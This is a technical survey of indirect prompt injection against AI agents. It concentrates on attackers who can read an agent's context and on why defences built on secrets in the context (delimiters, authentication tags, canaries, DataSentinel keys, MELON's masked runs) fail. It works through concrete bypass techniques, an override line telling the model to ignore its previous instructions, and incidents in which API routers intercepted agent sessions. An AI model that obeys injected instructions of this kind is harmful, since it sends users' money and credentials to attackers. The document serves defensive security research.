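# Attackers Who Can Read an AI Agent's Full Context

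## What an agent's context contains and what an attacker may know

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for someone by calling tools, such as a mail client, a web browser or a payment service. The model's only input is the text that the program gives it, which is called the agent's context. At each step, the context contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the list of available tools, the agent's earlier actions and whatever the tools have returned. A session is one continuous run of an agent for one user.

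Some of the text in an agent's context comes from strangers, who can use it to try to give the agent orders. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Most of their tests assume that the attacker writes the text without seeing the session it will land in. In a typical example, Google's security tests for its Gemini 2.5 models, an attacker sends the user an email meant to draw private data out of the conversation. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that this attacker "has no prior knowledge of the conversation history", so the same email has to work across many different conversations. This assumption is reasonable for a spammer but fits poorly for someone who has taken over one of the agent's own tools, or a relay between the agent and its model, because the session's text passes through those places.

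### One run, step by step

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an incomplete request, in which a user asks an agent with access to a mailbox and a bank account to "pay my latest electricity bill". The amount and the account number are in the bill, so the agent must read the bill before it can pay.

An agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a request to call a tool or a final answer for the user, which ends the loop. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. For the electricity bill, the loop might go as follows.

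| Step | What enters the context | Who wrote it | What handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | System prompt, tool names and descriptions, local settings | Developer, tool makers, user | Agent program, model provider |
| Request | The instruction to pay the latest bill | User | Agent program, model provider |
| First tool call | A mailbox search for the bill | Model | Agent program, model provider, mail tool |
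| First result | The email and the bill, with amount and account number | The electricity company, or someone posing as it | Mail tool, agent program, model provider |
| Second tool call | A payment order | Model | Agent program, model provider, payment tool |
| Second result | A confirmation, perhaps with the new balance | Bank | Payment tool, agent program, model provider |
| End | A closing message to the user | Model | Agent program, model provider |

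Agents remove little from their context during a session. Each Codex prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and the program re-sends the entire conversation with every request, mainly so that OpenAI's servers don't have to store it. If the user then asks about a holiday booking in the same session, the new request also includes the bill and the bank's confirmation. Codex replaces the text with a condensed version only when it passes a set length.

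A single request sent late in a session therefore contains nearly the whole session. Codex lets the user choose which server receives these requests, provided the server supports the same interface. Whoever runs that server can read almost everything in the table, though the model's full reasoning is sent encrypted.

Many tools reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which servers offer outside tools to agents. Its design document, *Architecture* (2026), divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the agent program. It keeps the conversation and contains the clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. Servers "should not be able to read the whole conversation" or see into one another. Under this design, the mail server receives search terms and the payment server receives an account number and an amount, and neither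 sees what the other received.

That rule depends on well-behaved software, and the host has to enforce it. The model decides what to put into a tool's arguments after reading descriptions and results that the servers wrote, so a dishonest server can ask for more information than its job requires. The protocol also lets a server answer a call with a request for further input, which its client forwards to the host. The agent program does not necessarily restrict the tools either. Codex applies its sandbox, which limits the files and networks a tool can access, to its own command-line tool but leaves MCP tools to supply their own safeguards.

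### Where injected instructions enter

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a tool result, and the agent acts on them. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model. Trusted instructions and untrusted data reach the model as text in the same prompt. The indirect form works because current models do not perfectly separate the two, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains.

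In the bill-paying run, the obvious way in is the email. Greshake and colleagues also list web pages that an agent might retrieve, snippets that the user copies and pastes without reading closely, and short injections that tell the model to fetch longer ones from elsewhere. Weng and colleagues count six surfaces where outside text enters the context: tool descriptions, tool results, retrieved documents, stored memories, messages from other agents, and installed skills (packaged instructions for a type of job). Tool descriptions are in the context from start-up, so an injection can be in place before the user types anything.

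Whether a sentence counts as an injection depends on the rest of the session, so a list of suspicious phrases can't settle it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. That instruction is text to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

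The electricity bill poses the same difficulty, since the agent is supposed to take an account number from an email and send money to it. In the attack that Weng and colleagues describe, the bill includes a note requesting a second transfer of the same amount to another account as a service charge. This is a task-fitted injection, which is written to look like part of the task in progress. It uses the same payment tool as the real task, so a defence that only checks which tools the task requires will let it through.

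An attack can fit the agent's task even if the attacker hasn't read the session, though. Weng and colleagues imagine an attacker who has hijacked the tool that reads the bill, or who alters the bill on its way to the agent. But a fraudster who sends fake electricity bills to a million addresses can guess, without seeing any session, that some of the agents opening them will be about to pay an electricity bill.

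### Five things an attacker may have

Security papers usually rank attackers by how much they know about the system. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies them by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Knowledge runs from black-box (the attacker observes only inputs and outputs) through grey-box (the attacker also knows the architecture) to white-box (full access). That scale has no separate place for the content of a particular user's session. A scale for agents needs one, because an attacker may have a copy of the model without knowing what the user is doing, or may read every message the user sends without knowing which model is answering. It therefore helps to consider five things an attacker may have separately.

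The first thing an attacker may know is the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker who has them can calculate how a change in wording would shift the output instead of finding out by trial. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish this complete access from two weaker kinds, in which the attacker can query the model and see either output scores or only the finished text. If an agent is built on a freely downloadable model, an attacker can get complete access by downloading it.

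An attacker may also know the defence's design, meaning which filter, warning or check stands between the injected text and the agent's action. Security testers normally assume the attacker knows this, a convention that Nasr and colleagues trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. This is a reasonable assumption because researchers publish most of the defences they propose. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence it faces, while a static attack uses the same fixed set of texts against every defence.

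Session content covers everything that enters the context in a run like the one above, including the request, the amount, the names and the available tools. It also covers any session secret, which is a random marker or tag that a defence places in the context and relies on the attacker not knowing. The specific marker used in a session is session content, while the method of using markers is part of the design, which an attacker may have read about.

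The fourth thing an attacker may have is feedback from earlier attempts, and the amount varies widely. In one of the automated attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran, an attacking model proposed a text, received the target's response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It ran 32 such sequences for each test item. An attacker can often get this feedback from a private copy of the agent, where failed attempts alert nobody. Feedback from the victim's own agent is harder to get. It also overlaps with reading the session, because watching how a live agent reacts reveals what it is working on.

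Finally, an attacker who can only read the context may steal the contents of a session but cannot steer the agent. To do that, they must also be able to add text to the context. Their success then depends on where the text appears and how much they can write. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that injections near the end of a tool's response worked best, with average success of up to 70%. In a group of tasks set in the messaging service Slack, where the attacker controlled a large share of what the tools returned, attacks succeeded 92% of the time. The model is old, and these percentages will not carry over to current agents. But an attacker who compromises a tool can still write everything it returns, while one who sends an email can write only that email.

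### Blind, reading and adaptive attackers

A blind attacker writes an injection without seeing the session it will enter. A context-reading attacker sees some or all of the session first. Both terms concern only session content, whereas "adaptive" concerns the defence and the attempts made against it. A defence's survival against adaptive attacks therefore does not show that it would survive the strongest attacker. Published threat models show how much an attacker's access to the session can differ from its ability to adapt to the defence.

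The attacker in Shi and colleagues' work on Gemini is adaptive and mostly blind. This attacker adjusts the injected text to the defence under test, with many rounds of automated optimisation, but does not know the private data in the context or the user's earlier exchanges with the model. The goal is to find the single text that does best on average:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{d,\,u}\big[\,A(M(u, d, x),\, d)\,\big]$$

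Here *x* is the injected text, *u* is what the user has asked, *d* is the private data and *M* is the model. *A* equals 1 if the model's output contains a tool call that sends *d* to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The formula averages over *u* and *d* because a blind attacker must choose one *x* before learning which user and data it will meet. The attacker does not know the true mix of users and data either, so it practises on invented conversations meant to resemble that mix. An attacker who has read the session can tailor *x* to its *u* and *d*.

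Shi and colleagues allow that even this attacker may know the kind of task the user gives the agent, such as regularly summarising unread mail. They concentrate on texts that work everywhere partly because one such text takes little effort to make and can be sent to many people at once. A context-reading attack takes more effort per victim, at least while the attacker has to get into each session separately.

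Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) study nearly the reverse case in *ContextLure*. Their attacker has a read-only view of a conversation up to some cut-off point. The attacker picks out a fact, such as a failed transfer, and writes one message that presents the malicious action as a response to it. The message goes into an untrusted channel such as a tool result, a web page or an email. The attacker gets no trial runs against the victim within a case and does not need to know what defence, if any, is running. Han and colleagues suggest that malicious plugins and compromised retrieval systems (which look up documents for the agent) could realistically have such a view.

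A third combination is access to much of the session and plenty of feedback, but no knowledge of the defence's design. Participants had this combination in a contest that Nasr and colleagues held for more than 500 people. They saw the user's task, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls live, and could try again as often as they liked. The organisers disguised the models' names and did not tell participants that defences might be in place. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies running such exercises also give participants the details of the defences.

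A claim that an attacker can read the session should also specify how much of it. In the bill-paying run, the mail tool receives the search terms and supplies the email, but never receives the bank balance. The payment tool receives an account number and an amount, but not the email they came from. Han and colleagues' attacker has the earlier turns and nothing after the cut-off. Each of these can read only part of the session, while the agent program and the model's provider can read all or nearly all of it. A co-resident component, meaning a tool, plugin or other agent that runs in the same session or shares its memory or messages, can have any level of access in between, depending on what the host passes along.

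The usefulness of reading part of the context depends on the attack. When an agent searches a user's mail for the latest electricity bill, the query reveals most of the task, and a mail tool controlled by the attacker can put an injection in the result it returns. The query may be all the attacker needs to fit the injection to the task. However, the tool would not see a random marker in the system prompt unless something leaked it. Results from an experiment on one kind of partial reading therefore do not automatically apply to a defence that depends on a different part of the context.

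### How researchers count successes

Papers on these attacks often report attack success rate and utility under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task.

If the attacker receives money in 30 of 100 attacked runs of the bill-paying agent, and the agent pays the real bill in 80, the attack success rate is 30% and utility under attack is 80%. These add up to more than 100%, so the agent must have done both in at least 10 runs. The two rates would be the same whether the agent did both in 10 runs and neither in 0, or both in 18 and neither in 8. Users are probably least likely to notice the runs with both outcomes, since the bill is paid and the closing message looks right.

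Definitions of utility vary. Debenedetti and colleagues count a run towards utility only if the agent finishes the user's task with no adversarial side effects. If the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's in 18 runs, their figure would be 62%, while a looser count that includes those runs gives 80%. Han and colleagues report these overlapping runs separately. Neither utility nor attack success rate means much alone, because an agent that refuses every request scores zero on both.

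Most of the figures come from two benchmarks, or from tests built on them. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. It combines 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 test cases. In the bank, one user task is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The injected text fills a placeholder in the data the agent reads. The agent then chooses and calls its tools as it would in real use, and ordinary code checks whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It remains in regular use. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026)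 ran it on 13 models from six providers.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a simpler test that crosses 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. Each case skips the agent's planning and starts after the agent has called the right tool, when the model receives a single tool response containing the attacker's instruction. Thirty of the attacker instructions aim at direct harm, such as unlocking a door or moving money, and succeed if the model's next step is to call the harmful tool. The other 32 aim at stealing data, and succeed only if the model both fetches the data and sends it off. A second version of the test begins every injection with a fixed line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, which raised the success rate against a GPT-4 agent from 24% to 47%. The main results leave out runs in which the model produced unusable output,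 so they are not directly comparable with rates that count every run.

The injection texts supplied with AgentDojo and InjecAgent use almost no knowledge of the agent's context. AgentDojo's standard injection names the model and the user and poses as a message from the user, but its wording is otherwise the same whatever the user has asked for. InjecAgent's attacker instructions do not change with the user's request either. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks and attackers with more knowledge, and they warned that a fixed set of attacks is easy to defend against. Many defence papers nonetheless report results on the supplied texts, and a low attack success rate on those texts is weak evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who has seen material in the agent's context.

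## What reading the session adds in theory, and which secrets stop protecting

The easiest way to work out what an attacker gains by reading the session first is to model the attack as a game. The defender fixes the agent, then the attacker picks a text to inject. In this game, reading the session never lowers the attacker's best possible chance of success, and it helps most when a defence relies on a secret in the context.

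### The best text with and without a view

Let *p(x, s)* be the chance that text *x* succeeds in session *s*. As in the formula for the Gemini attacks, a blind attacker does best with the text that has the highest average success:

$$B = \max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,p(x, s)\,\big]$$

A context-reading attacker sees a view *v* before choosing. The view may be the whole session or only a search query. The attacker then picks the text that does best across the sessions consistent with that view:

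$$R = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,p(x, s) \mid v\,\big]\Big]$$

*R* is never smaller than *B*, because the reader could ignore the view and always send the blind attacker's best text, which would succeed at rate *B*. They need to switch only when the view shows that another text would do better. For the same reason, adding material to a view never lowers the best success rate an attacker can achieve. Decision theorists call the difference between *R* and *B* the value of information. It is zero if the same text is best in every session.

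This result applies to an attacker who makes the best possible choice. A real attacker may misread the session, or tailor a text to it so clumsily that it does worse than a well-tested generic one. The game also assumes that reading the session has no downside for the attacker and that what they see is genuine. If reading sets off an alarm, or if the defender plants false details for intruders to find, access could hurt an attacker more than it helps.

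Suppose an agent handles four tasks, all equally likely, and the attacker has a text fitted to each. A fitted text succeeds 60% of the time on its own task and 10% of the time on the others. A blind attacker, who can't see the task, has to pick one and succeeds (60 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 22.5% of the time. An attacker who has seen the task picks the matching text and succeeds 60% of the time. Now add a generic text that works 45% of the time on any task. The blind attacker switches to it, while the attacker who has seen the task keeps using the matching text, so the gap between them shrinks from 37.5 points to 15.

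| Texts the attacker has | Knows nothing about the task | Has narrowed it to two tasks | Knows the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fitted texts | 22.5% | 35% | 60% |
| Four fitted texts and a generic one | 45% | 45% | 60% |

The middle column shows that a partial view can be worthless. An attacker who has narrowed the task to two possibilities gets only 35% from a fitted text, so they would do better to send the generic text they would have sent without looking.

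The table also shows how a defence can look better than it is. A filter that catches only the generic text would move the attacker from the bottom row to the top one, which halves the blind attacker's success but leaves the reader's at 60%. A benchmark made up of generic texts would record a large improvement.

A blind attacker can compensate for not seeing the session. If 70% of sessions involve the same task, a text fitted to that task succeeds 45% of the time, as often as the generic text. If the attacker can get all four fitted texts into one session, and each succeeds or fails independently, at least one works about 71% of the time, which is more often than the single text of an attacker who can read the session. A blind attacker can also write a conditional instruction whose request depends on what else is in the context, so that the model, which can see the session, does the fitting.

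### Kerckhoffs's principle and keys in the context

Guessing and retrying help an attacker much less if an injection has to contain a random marker to succeed. Defences that use such markers borrow from Kerckhoffs's principle, which was originally meant for military ciphers. It assumes that the enemy knows the design but doesn't have the key. Too many people handle a system for its design to stay secret, but a small group can keep a key secret and replace it quickly if it leaks.

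Designers of injection defences often make the same assumption. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) assumes the attacker knows the user's data, the weights of every model involved and the wording of the detector's instruction. Only a random key is kept secret, which the paper describes as a standard assumption in cryptographic systems.

In ordinary cryptography, it is reasonable to assume the key is secret because it doesn't travel with the message. A language model has no separate place to keep a key, so if a defence tells the model to trust only text with a certain marker, the marker has to be in the context, next to the text it is supposed to control. An attacker who can read that part of the context knows the marker like any other known detail of the system, so by Kerckhoffs's standard the defence has no key.

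Making the marker longer doesn't help against an attacker who can read it. A 128-bit marker has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker who tested a billion of them every second for a century would have roughly one chance in 10²⁰ of finding the right one. An attacker who has read the marker only has to copy its 32 hexadecimal characters. Doubling the length would make the marker vastly harder to guess but would add only 32 characters to copy.

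An attacker who controls a relay that carries requests to the model can read the marker, but one who has only compromised a mail tool normally has to guess it.

### Delimiters, authentication tags and canaries

Randomised delimiters are the simplest of these session secrets. The program puts a random string before and after each piece of outside text and tells the model to treat everything in between as data. An attacker who can read the session can copy the closing string to make their instructions appear to come after the data has ended, which a blind attacker can't do because they don't know the string.

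Some models followed injected instructions even when the injection used the wrong delimiters. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested random delimiters against injections containing invented ones that didn't match. GPT-3.5 still carried out the attacker's goal 69% of the time when the goal was to show a link, 100% when it was to answer a question and 96% when it was to classify text. Knowing the real delimiters could have added little to those rates. These are old models, and a newer one that checks delimiters more carefully would give an attacker who can read them a larger advantage over one who has to guess.

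Wang and colleagues proposed authentication tags as a stronger alternative. For each query, their program creates five tags with HMAC, a standard method for computing a short code from a message and a secret key. One marks the user's instruction and another marks the outside text. The other three label the model's reasoning, its answer to the user and its answer to anyone else. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model to answer every instruction it finds and put each answer under the correct label. Ordinary code then extracts the answer to the user and discards the rest.

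In tests by Wang and colleagues, attackers who knew this design but had to invent their own tags never succeeded against GPT-3.5 and succeeded between 26% and 34% of the time against a small Llama 3 model. The researchers also tested what they called a worst case, in which the attacker used the Llama model's weights to optimise an injection. It succeeded 70% of the time without the defence and never with it. Even this attacker had to practise on different tags from those in the final test.

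The final check still depends on the model, even though ordinary code performs it. The code only looks for the right tag, which appears in the prompt. An attacker who can read the prompt doesn't need the HMAC key, because they can ask the model to put its answer to the injection under the user's tag. If the model complies, the code will accept the answer.

Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who had the real tags, so the damage from reading them is unknown. Their closest experiment removed the tags but kept the instruction to sort the answers. Adaptive attacks on GPT-3.5 then succeeded between 6% and 18% of the time, depending on the goal. These rates are far below those for random delimiters, which suggests that much of the protection came from the sorting instruction rather than the secrecy of the tags. An attacker with the real tags might succeed more often, because the model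 would still have instructions to trust them.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a more general reason not to rely on marking. It uses Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a worst-case model can undo any marking that keeps different texts distinct. The original text is still recoverable, so the marking itself can't stop a model from obeying it. Real models may behave much better, but that has to come from training or luck.

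A canary token is a random string that serves as an alarm. A program might put one in the system prompt and block any outgoing message that contains it. This catches a blind attacker who asks the agent to send everything it can see, but an attacker who has read the canary can ask for the same material without that string. The canary also gives no warning when a relay copies the context on its way to the model, because the agent doesn't have to send the string anywhere unusual.

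Some defences use special tokens that don't need to be secret. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) adds tokens to the prompt and assumes that the attacker knows even their embeddings, the numbers that represent them inside the model. The defence relies on the attacker being unable to change those tokens.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) similarly assumes an attacker who knows the prompt, the data and the format that separates one message from another. In its design, library code assembles the messages, and a well-written library prevents untrusted text from becoming a real message boundary. An attacker can type a lookalike boundary that may fool the model, but it remains text inside an untrusted message. Chen and colleagues therefore also train the model to ignore instructions in such messages. With up to 800 attempts at each task, the attacker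 succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.8% against an earlier model trained for the same purpose. This protection is imperfect, but it doesn't depend on keeping the context secret.

### Secrets in a second model call

A defence can also keep its secret out of the agent's context by putting it in a separate model call. A plugin that reads the agent's session would not find the secret, but a relay that carried both calls would. Data Sentinel and MELON both work this way, and both failed against attackers who had never seen the secret.

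Data Sentinel, the detector that Liu and colleagues built, screens outside text before the agent's main model acts on it. The program generates a random seven-character key and instructs a detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, which is the text being screened. If the reply contains the key, the program accepts the text as clean. If the key is missing, the program rejects the text on the assumption that an injected instruction distracted the detection model.

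A detector that is easy to distract therefore works better, so Liu and colleagues trained theirs to be more vulnerable to injection than an ordinary model. In each round of training, they optimised injections to hijack the main model while leaving the detector's answer intact. They then adjusted the detector so that it failed to repeat the key when it read those injections but still repeated it for clean text. In their tests, the finished detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of injections.

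*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this key-based detection that doesn't require knowing the key. The injected text tells the model to repeat a key if the prompt contains an instruction to do so, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The detection model's prompt contains that instruction, so the model returns the key. The main model's prompt doesn't contain it, so that model carries out the attacker's task.

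Choudhary and colleagues tried this against 500 detection instructions, each with a different random key, and obtained the key 94% of the time. Data Sentinel caught fewer than 13% of the injections for six of the seven attacker tasks, and less than 2% for one of those six. For the seventh, text summarisation, it caught about half. Liu and colleagues had trained the detector to be more likely to follow injected instructions, which helped the attack because the instruction to return the key was itself injected.

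A session secret can fail even when nobody outside the session has read it. The attacker in this case could not see the key, but it was in the same prompt as the injection, so the attacker could write an instruction telling the model to use it.

Nasr and colleagues defeated Data Sentinel in a different way in their larger study of adaptive attacks. They trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that score well. The main model was told either to judge a text's sentiment or to classify it as spam or not, and the attacker tried to make it do the other task. One successful injection presented spam detection as the main job and described sentiment as a clue to the answer. The attacks got past the detector in every case, and the main model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

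MELON (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for actions that don't depend on the user's request. A hijacked agent mostly follows the injected text, so it should do much the same thing if the user's request is missing. At each step, MELON runs the model twice. The original run has the full context. The masked run has only the tool results and a neutral prompt to summarise them and follow any instructions they contain.

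MELON saves every tool call that the masked run proposes, because the original run may not reach the injected task until several steps later. Before the agent carries out a real call, MELON compares it with all the saved ones. It turns each call into a short description, measures how similar the descriptions are in meaning, and stops the agent if the similarity is above 0.8. In the bill-paying example, an email that simply orders a transfer to the attacker should produce that transfer in both runs.

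On AgentDojo's supplied attacks, MELON reduced the average attack success rate against GPT-4o from 16% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 80% to 68%, and roughly doubled the number of model calls. Under the benchmark's standard injection, most of the successful attacks achieved their goal in the agent's written reply, which MELON doesn't check. Zhu and colleagues assumed that attackers could not see the model's inputs or outputs.

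Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with an automated search in which a model repeatedly rewrote the injection in response to feedback. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, by chance finding texts that triggered the malicious call in the original run but not in the masked one. With full details of MELON, the search soon produced an instruction for any system summarising the text to ignore the malicious part, and the success rate rose to 95%.

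That 19-point increase came from knowing the defence's design, but the first 76% required knowing neither the design nor the hidden prompt. MELON made attacks harder for people who didn't know about it. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, it lowered the share of successful submissions on five of the six model settings, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%, but participants still produced 69 successful injections against it.

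Zhu and colleagues also described a version of MELON with many different neutral prompts, and proved a limit on how often it would miss an attack. Let *μ* be the average similarity between the attack's real and masked actions, *θ* the threshold for an alarm and *n* the number of prompts. If *μ* is above *θ*, the chance of a miss is at most

$$\exp\big(-2n(\mu - \theta)^2\big)$$

With 100 prompts, a threshold of 0.5 and an average similarity of 0.7, that is about 0.0003. But a conditional injection is designed to make the two runs differ. If it lowers the average similarity to 0.3, then by the same calculation 100 prompts will miss the attack almost every time. Keeping the neutral prompts secret would not necessarily help. One injection that Nasr and colleagues published makes the malicious action depend on the user's actual task and gives a harmless instruction for every other task, so the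 wording of the neutral prompt doesn't matter.

None of these attacks required reading a victim's live session, but the ones by Nasr and colleagues had other advantages. The search could try up to 800 injections on the same task and use the agent's responses to improve them, which is how an injection could end up naming the user's task. The attack on Data Sentinel used a score based partly on how likely the detection model was to produce the secret key, information an outsider would rarely have. Choudhary and colleagues' attack is better evidence that a blind attacker can succeed, because they wrote it by hand and needed only the general form of the detector's instruction. Against a defence like MELON, an attacker who read the session could skip many rounds of trial and error, because they would know which task to put in the condition.

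### When a key outside the model survives a reader

Unlike a marker in the context, a digital signature still prevents forgery when an attacker can read it. The signer uses a private key to compute a code from an exact message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but reading the message, the code and the public key doesn't let an attacker produce a valid code for a different message.

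Suppose the electricity company signs each bill, including the amount and account number, and the payment tool refuses any transfer without a matching signature. An attacker who has read the whole session could add a convincing note about a service charge, and the model might believe it. The payment tool would still refuse to send money to the attacker's account, because the company never signed a bill with that account number.

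This works only if the private key stays out of the context and out of reach of the agent's tools. An agent that can ask a tool to sign any message is nearly as dangerous as one that holds the key, since an injected instruction could make it request a signature. Ordinary code also has to enforce the result of the signature check. If the code only reports the result to the model, an attacker can try to persuade the model to proceed after a failed check.

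The check must also cover the content. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, attaches a short hash to each prompt, computed from information such as its origin, content and metadata. Code can then reject a prompt with an invalid hash before the model reads it. The hash is visible in the context, but copying it onto a different instruction would not work if the code recomputes the hash from the new content. The calculation must also include a secret that the attacker doesn't have. Otherwise, anyone who knows the method can compute a valid hash for their own instruction.

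Dongol's comparison of two kinds of approval shows what can go wrong when a check covers too little. In both cases, a user named Alice approves a reply before her agent sends it, and the agent's memory also contains private data. Under tool approval, her decision lets the agent send one message with any content, so an injection can make it send the private data instead of her reply. Under call approval, the agent may send only the exact message Alice approved, so an injected message fails unless it is identical.

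Even call approval, which checks for exact content, leaks some information in Dongol's model. If the private data matches the approved reply, the injected message goes out slightly earlier than the planned one would have. An attacker who can see the timing learns that the data and the reply are the same. This leak is small compared with losing the data itself.

An attacker who can read the session can also reuse a genuine approval. If the payment tool accepts a signed order for €80 and keeps no record of it, the attacker can inject an instruction for the agent to submit the same order again. The signed part of the order therefore needs a unique number or an expiry date, and the tool has to record which orders it has already carried out.

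Some protection needs no key. Dongol proves that an agent with a fixed plan can prevent a broad class of injected leaks if, when it first reads untrusted text, a monitor outside the model permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The proof holds even if the model obeys injections and uses private data in its calls, but it assumes that each injection makes only one call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It also excludes tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker or a compromised tool that reads the agent's query before writing its answer.

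Finally, a valid signature proves who signed a message, not that the message is honest. Chang and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises a trusted source can avoid restrictions that apply only to untrusted ones. Someone who takes over the electricity company's billing system can put their own account number on a bill and sign it with a valid signature, and the payment tool will accept it.

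## Observed cases of outsiders reading agent sessions

Outsiders have read a good deal of the traffic between customers and AI models, often by getting into a company that carries or processes the requests. The evidence comes from incidents in which someone was caught taking data, surveys in which researchers sent bait through publicly available services and watched who accessed it, and demonstrations in which researchers attacked a real product. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not that criminals are using it.

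### Why an API router can read everything

An API router is a service that gives customers a single address for models from many companies. Developers use routers to manage keys, cut costs and switch to another model when one fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

The agent has one encrypted connection to the router, and the router has another to the company that runs the model. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router checks the customer's credential, picks one of its own accounts with a model provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, returns the reply and records usage for billing. The router has to decrypt the request to do this, so it holds both the request and the reply in plain text.

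Agents such as Codex re-send the conversation at every step, so one request late in the session gives the router nearly all of it, including any random marker a defence has placed in the prompt.

The router can also change this traffic. The model's reply passes back through the router, and the agent runs whatever tool call arrives. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that the agent can't tell whether the router has replaced the provider's response. A signature from the provider would reveal a substitution, but according to the blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), no major provider signs its tool calls. The post adds that none of the four agent frameworks tested, including Claude Code and Codex, checked whether replies had been altered.

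A malicious router can let the model write a correct payment order and then replace the account number, without persuading the model of anything. Strictly speaking, this isn't prompt injection, and training a model to ignore injected instructions doesn't stop it.

Customers may not know how many intermediaries handle their requests. A router can pass a request to another router or a reseller before it reaches the machine that runs the model, and each intermediary has access to the full text. One proposed remedy is attested routers, which run in sealed hardware that can prove what software it is running.

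### What surveys of routers found

In *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues surveyed 428 live routers. They bought access to 28 from storefronts on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Their bait included credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

| What the routers did | Number of routers |
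|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Used adaptive triggers to evade detection | 2 |
| Touched the researchers' AWS credentials | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency from the researchers' wallet | 1 |

About 2% of the routers injected code and 4% touched the AWS credentials. These rates describe cheap and free routers from informal markets, and established commercial services may do better. The true rates among the routers tested may be higher, because the test would miss a router that copied every session but never used the bait, or one whose trigger never fired.

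Liu and colleagues also showed how an apparently harmless router can expose its customers. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and other people used it to generate 100 million tokens and run more than seven Codex sessions. They then set up weakly protected decoys, which attracted two billion tokens of billed traffic. The researchers could see 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions in this traffic, and they counted 401 sessions in "YOLO mode", in which the agent acts without asking for approval.

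The decoys are the clearest evidence that strangers read real agent sessions, not just single questions to a chatbot. A router operator looking for cheap capacity may send customers' requests through a stolen key or an unprotected relay without asking who controls it. Researchers ran these decoys, but a criminal running the same ones could have read the sessions and answered the requests. In many of the sessions, nobody was approving the agent's actions.

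*KeyPooling* (2026) concerns a narrower leak, between customers of the same relay. Model providers cache recently processed prompts so that new requests with the same opening text run faster, and they normally keep different customers' caches separate. A relay that sends many customers' requests through one account can undo that separation. One customer might then be able to tell from the speed of a reply that another had recently sent the same text. An attacker could use this to test a guess about someone's prompt, which would reveal much less than reading the prompt.

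A far larger leak remains unconfirmed. In September 2026, *“中转站6TB”泄露* (2026) ("The 6 TB relay leak"), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, described a claim circulating among engineers. A security researcher had reportedly found, in about six terabytes of router data, credentials for the internal systems of 19 technology companies and seven research institutions.

### Thefts from the companies that run the models

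Sending requests directly to a well-behaved router doesn't protect them from an intruder inside the company that runs the model. The security company Dragos found this by sending about two million test prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported evidence of theft at three providers.

Each of Dragos's canary prompts contained unique web links and fake secrets, including AWS keys that opened only empty accounts. If anyone used a key, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read and which model, router and privacy setting were involved. None of the three AI providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

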